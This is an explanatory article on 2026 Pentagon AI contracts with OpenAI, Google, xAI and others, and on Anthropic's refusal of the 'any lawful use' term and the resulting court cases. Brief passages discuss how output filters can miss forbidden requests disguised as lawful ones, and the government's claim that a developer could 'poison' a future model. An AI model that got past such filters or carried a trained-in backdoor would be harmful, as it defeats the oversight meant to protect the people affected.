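Where the contract's wording is weak, OpenAI relies on technical safeguards and its own staff. It runs the models in the cloud, operates and updates its own filters, and has employees with security clearances working with the government. If this works as described, OpenAI's claim to have more guardrails than Anthropic is plausible on this point. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, recorded risk scores for prompts, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the scores and that the system could not block anything.

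The filters can catch a request that openly describes a forbidden use, but they are less likely to help when a forbidden request looks like a lawful one. A table of phone coordinates may not show whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to people in Ohio, and a list of targets may not show whether anyone will check it before a strike. Cleared employees could ask about these details, but the Pentagon has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff, and The Intercept noted that OpenAI had not explained how its experts could oversee an organisation that large. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told employees that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology.

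It is also unclear what happens when a filter blocks a lawful request. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, but the contract extracts contain no such clause and permit use for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon could argue that the filter blocks a use it has paid for.

The Pentagon tried to address model refusals in its contract with OpenAI. Through its lawsuit, The Intercept obtained a version of the agreement, numbered P00003, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to a version with that number. OpenAI said that the text was an early draft, that it had rejected the language and that the signed contract did not include it. The Pentagon also denied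 agreeing to the clause.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the text was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official then suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". It is unclear from the public evidence whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause. Even if it did, the February signature came three weeks before the company announced its classified agreement, which may have different terms. But according to OpenAI, the Pentagon did ask for a model that would seldom refuse.

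### What Google, xAI and the others accepted

Google conceded more on safeguards. On 27 April 2026 it amended an existing contract to allow use of its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. These terms come from press reports, since Google has not published the contract.

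Google's contract describes the system as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and adds that customers "should not" use it that way. The wording expressly includes target selection, which OpenAI's extracts do not mention. But "should not" imposes no enforceable obligation, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI pointed out in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. The oversight condition may also apply to surveillance, in which case even this non-binding wording permits supervised mass surveillance. The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful government operations.

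Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee against some kinds of mass domestic surveillance, whereas Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. On the available text, though, Google's terms are clearly weaker.

Google can still decline to build a particular weapon. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that turns spoken commands into instructions for drone swarms. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but internal records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that it withdrew after an ethics review. The decision was much like the restraint Google pledged in 2018, but no public rule now requires it, and it does not limit what the Pentagon does with Gemini.

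Less is known about the other suppliers. xAI agreed to classified use in February 2026 "without apparent restrictions", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. On 1 May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed eight suppliers that had agreed to "lawful operational use": Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Reflection had not yet released a model to the public.

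Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond this phrase. She asked for the full text and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft or Oracle negotiated any limits. The work still went ahead. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September officials were describing early deployments of models tuned for military use.

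### How Google's staff responded

On the day Google signed the deal, more than 600 of its employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse it (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). They argued that Google could not know how the Pentagon used its models on classified networks, so only refusing all classified work could guarantee that the models caused no harm. The clauses Google accepted support this argument, since they give the company neither a veto nor a promise it could enforce.

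Many employees learned of the contract from the news. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted that Google would not give in. Two research scientists, Andreas Kirsch and Alex Turner, publicly attacked the contract. Turner later resigned and described his campaign against it in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. A Google director left in June over the company's military contracts, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

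In 2018 about 4,000 signatures had helped to end Google's work on Project Maven. This time the letter reached around 1,000 signatures, and Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military. Former and current employees gave Nolan several reasons for their weaker position, including layoffs and the closure of internal mailing lists staff had once used to organise. Refusing was also riskier in 2026 than in 2018, when Google gave up one contract, because its managers had just seen the government try to exclude Anthropic from all federal work. OpenAI's staff and customers had more success, since the March additions followed their protests and Altman admitted that the original deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic".

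DeepMind's British employees have since turned to collective bargaining. They launched a union campaign in May, and on 12 November two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee to trigger a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relayed a WIRED report. By 1 December supporters were preparing for a vote. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) found that much of their concern was about the Israeli military's use of Google's technology. They also want a general right to refuse work on ethical grounds. That right would let an engineer stay off a military project, but it would not change what Google's contract allows the Pentagon to do.

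## Anthropic's refusal of the "any lawful use" term and the court cases

By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary usage policy, but they still barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had worked under both limits for two years, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

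### The two limits

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models fail, not from second-guessing the military's expertise. Its reason for limiting surveillance was mainly legal. Anthropic argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

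The first reason will no longer apply if the models become reliable enough, whereas the second gets stronger as they improve. The refusal was not purely an engineering judgement, since Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

Both limits were purely contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic delivered a finished model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers tested before deployment. After that, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only through a contractor or a newspaper, if at all.

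The limit on autonomous warfare also seems to have blocked little that the Pentagon was doing at the time. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* described a system that summarised information and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. The dispute was mostly about future uses and who could rule them out.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft clauses by email. Hegseth's January memorandum then required the term in every AI contract, which must have left Michael little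 room to compromise.

Two episodes made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to either limit. If that is accurate, it was a poor offer, because officials may have only minutes to decide. The second episode concerned the operation on 3 January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

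Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. Hegseth might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both a danger and a necessity.

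Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the designation in a post and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Just Security published an analysis arguing that this boycott went far beyond his legal authority, and the government later conceded in court that no statute supported it.

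Anthropic received the formal designations on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In a memo two days earlier, he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat".

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth had invoked two statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code protects the Pentagon's national security systems. According to the law firm Jones Walker, section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, applies across federal procurement. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review exclusions under section 4713.

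| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | A list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, but also the word "manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's actions | 8 April: refused to suspend the exclusion |
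| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2-1 |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She found that the company's public statements about weapons and surveillance were protected, and that officials had themselves tied the punishment to those statements. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology and "arrogance". Michael complained in his four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that Anthropic was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

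The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. This has some support, because Hegseth had already threatened to impose this penalty if Anthropic refused the term. Lin rejected the argument partly because no one at the Pentagon had called the limits a security risk in the two years they had been in place. She also noted that government lawyers now feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, so signing would not have removed the supposed danger. That point is not conclusive, since the Pentagon might have trusted a company that signed more than one that refused. The breadth of the orders is better evidence of retaliation. Fear of tampered military software doesn't explain why the federal housing finance regulator had to give up Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it for unrelated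 civilian work.

During the case, the government also changed its claim about the risk Anthropic posed. In March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. In its defence, Anthropic produced evidence that it had no access to deployed models, which also meant it could not police its own limits on their use. The government then dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers of defence software could attempt this, and that the Pentagon tested each new Claude model before using it.

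Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms does not fit its definition. She also found procedural faults. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth did not tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, although the law requires it, and Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand. Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and she left it free to end its contracts by lawful means.

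### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, said the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. In April, the same three judges had declined to suspend the exclusion, weighing financial harm to one company against interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

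Katsas relied on the words "any person" and "manipulate". As Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions were no defence. Anthropic had said it had no back door or remote kill switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber". He also said Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude in search of a milder remedy.

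The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it had received the 3 March determination only on 19 March. Katsas held that any error was harmless because the company had since put its case to Hegseth, who refused in June to reconsider. On free speech, he found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

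Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent she read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it means deliberate subversion and deceit, which a contractor does not commit by honestly enforcing its published restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

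Henderson has the better reading of the statute. If ordinary training counts as manipulation, every AI developer poses the risk that the law describes. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, which seems to give it at least as much power to "deny" a function as Anthropic has. The main difference is that OpenAI signed the term. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objected that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The majority's point about future versions has some force, though, because the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release, and testing on that schedule may miss something a developer has trained in.

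The different statutes explain much of the split between the courts. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower section 3252. But the same First Amendment applied in both courts, and on that claim the judges disagreed about what had caused Anthropic's exclusion. Lin was also reviewing the President's order and Hegseth's boycott, which repeatedly referred to ideology, whereas the D.C. Circuit was reviewing one procurement decision. Katsas considered whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for supporting regulation, while Lin considered whether it had punished the company for publicly criticising the Pentagon's position. That criticism is much harder to separate from Anthropic's refusal.

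On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The case was still listed as ongoing in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

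In California, the government had appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The exclusion under section 4713 remains in force, so Anthropic's victory over the other designation has not reopened the Pentagon's systems to Claude.

### The cost of refusing

Civilian agencies dropped Claude almost immediately. FedScoop reported that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had used it for summaries, drafting and decision support. NASA was piloting one Claude chatbot and preparing another. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full set of orders would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

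Those are Anthropic's own forecasts, and the March injunction kept most of the orders from taking full effect. The government pointed out that the company's revenue kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was already in force. For the same reason, nobody can say what the orders would have cost Anthropic without it. The September ruling may do further damage. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

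The Pentagon had to replace Claude, which its staff relied on and which had until recently been the only large language model publicly known to run on its classified systems. Technicians had to remove it one integration at a time. In early March the department's chief information officer set a 180-day limit for the removal. In September, Vincent reported that the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October.

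Some parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's help. In April the White House discussed collaborating with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports that month, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

### Who should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The serious argument behind the rhetoric is that voters can replace a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but the public has no say over Anthropic's usage policy. Thayer (2026) made a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argued that it makes operations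 uncertain if it supplies a critical tool and keeps control over lawful uses of it. Michael's account of the "real time" phone call is the best example of this concern, which Hegseth shared.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, and "not private companies, makes military decisions", but held that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for a use the product can't safely serve. Aircraft manufacturers set similar limits when they publish a maximum load, and an air force that wants to carry more buys a bigger aircraft. The limit on autonomous warfare is of this kind, and Anthropic probably knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails.

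The surveillance limit fits less well, because Anthropic was judging, at least in part, that some lawful surveillance should be off limits until the law catches up. Legislators usually make that decision, so the complaint about unelected executives is stronger here. Even so, a refusal is a veto only if the buyer has no other supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from", and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the deadline expired.

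The Pentagon could therefore have ended the contract and bought another model, and both sides accept that it had the right to do so. They disagree about the further penalty, and there Anthropic has the stronger case, because a developer cannot meaningfully set its own limits if refusing one customer may lose it the business of many others. Of the 16 outside briefs listed in the D.C. Circuit's opinion, 15 supported Anthropic, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google, and Thayer filed the other.

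But winning that case would not settle what the military may do with AI. Anthropic's limits bound only the Pentagon's use of Claude, and the Pentagon has since found eight suppliers willing to accept "lawful operational use". The two parties to a contract can also agree to change it at any time, often without the public seeing the new text. Anthropic's reason for the surveillance limit was that the law is out of date, which is an argument for Congress to act.

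Congress has tried to close part of the gap. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal records from data brokers, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill was not about AI and would not have restricted autonomous weapons, which no US law prohibits. A law restricting data purchases or autonomous weapons would bind the Pentagon whichever AI model it used, and would narrow what every "any lawful use" contract permits, without renegotiation.
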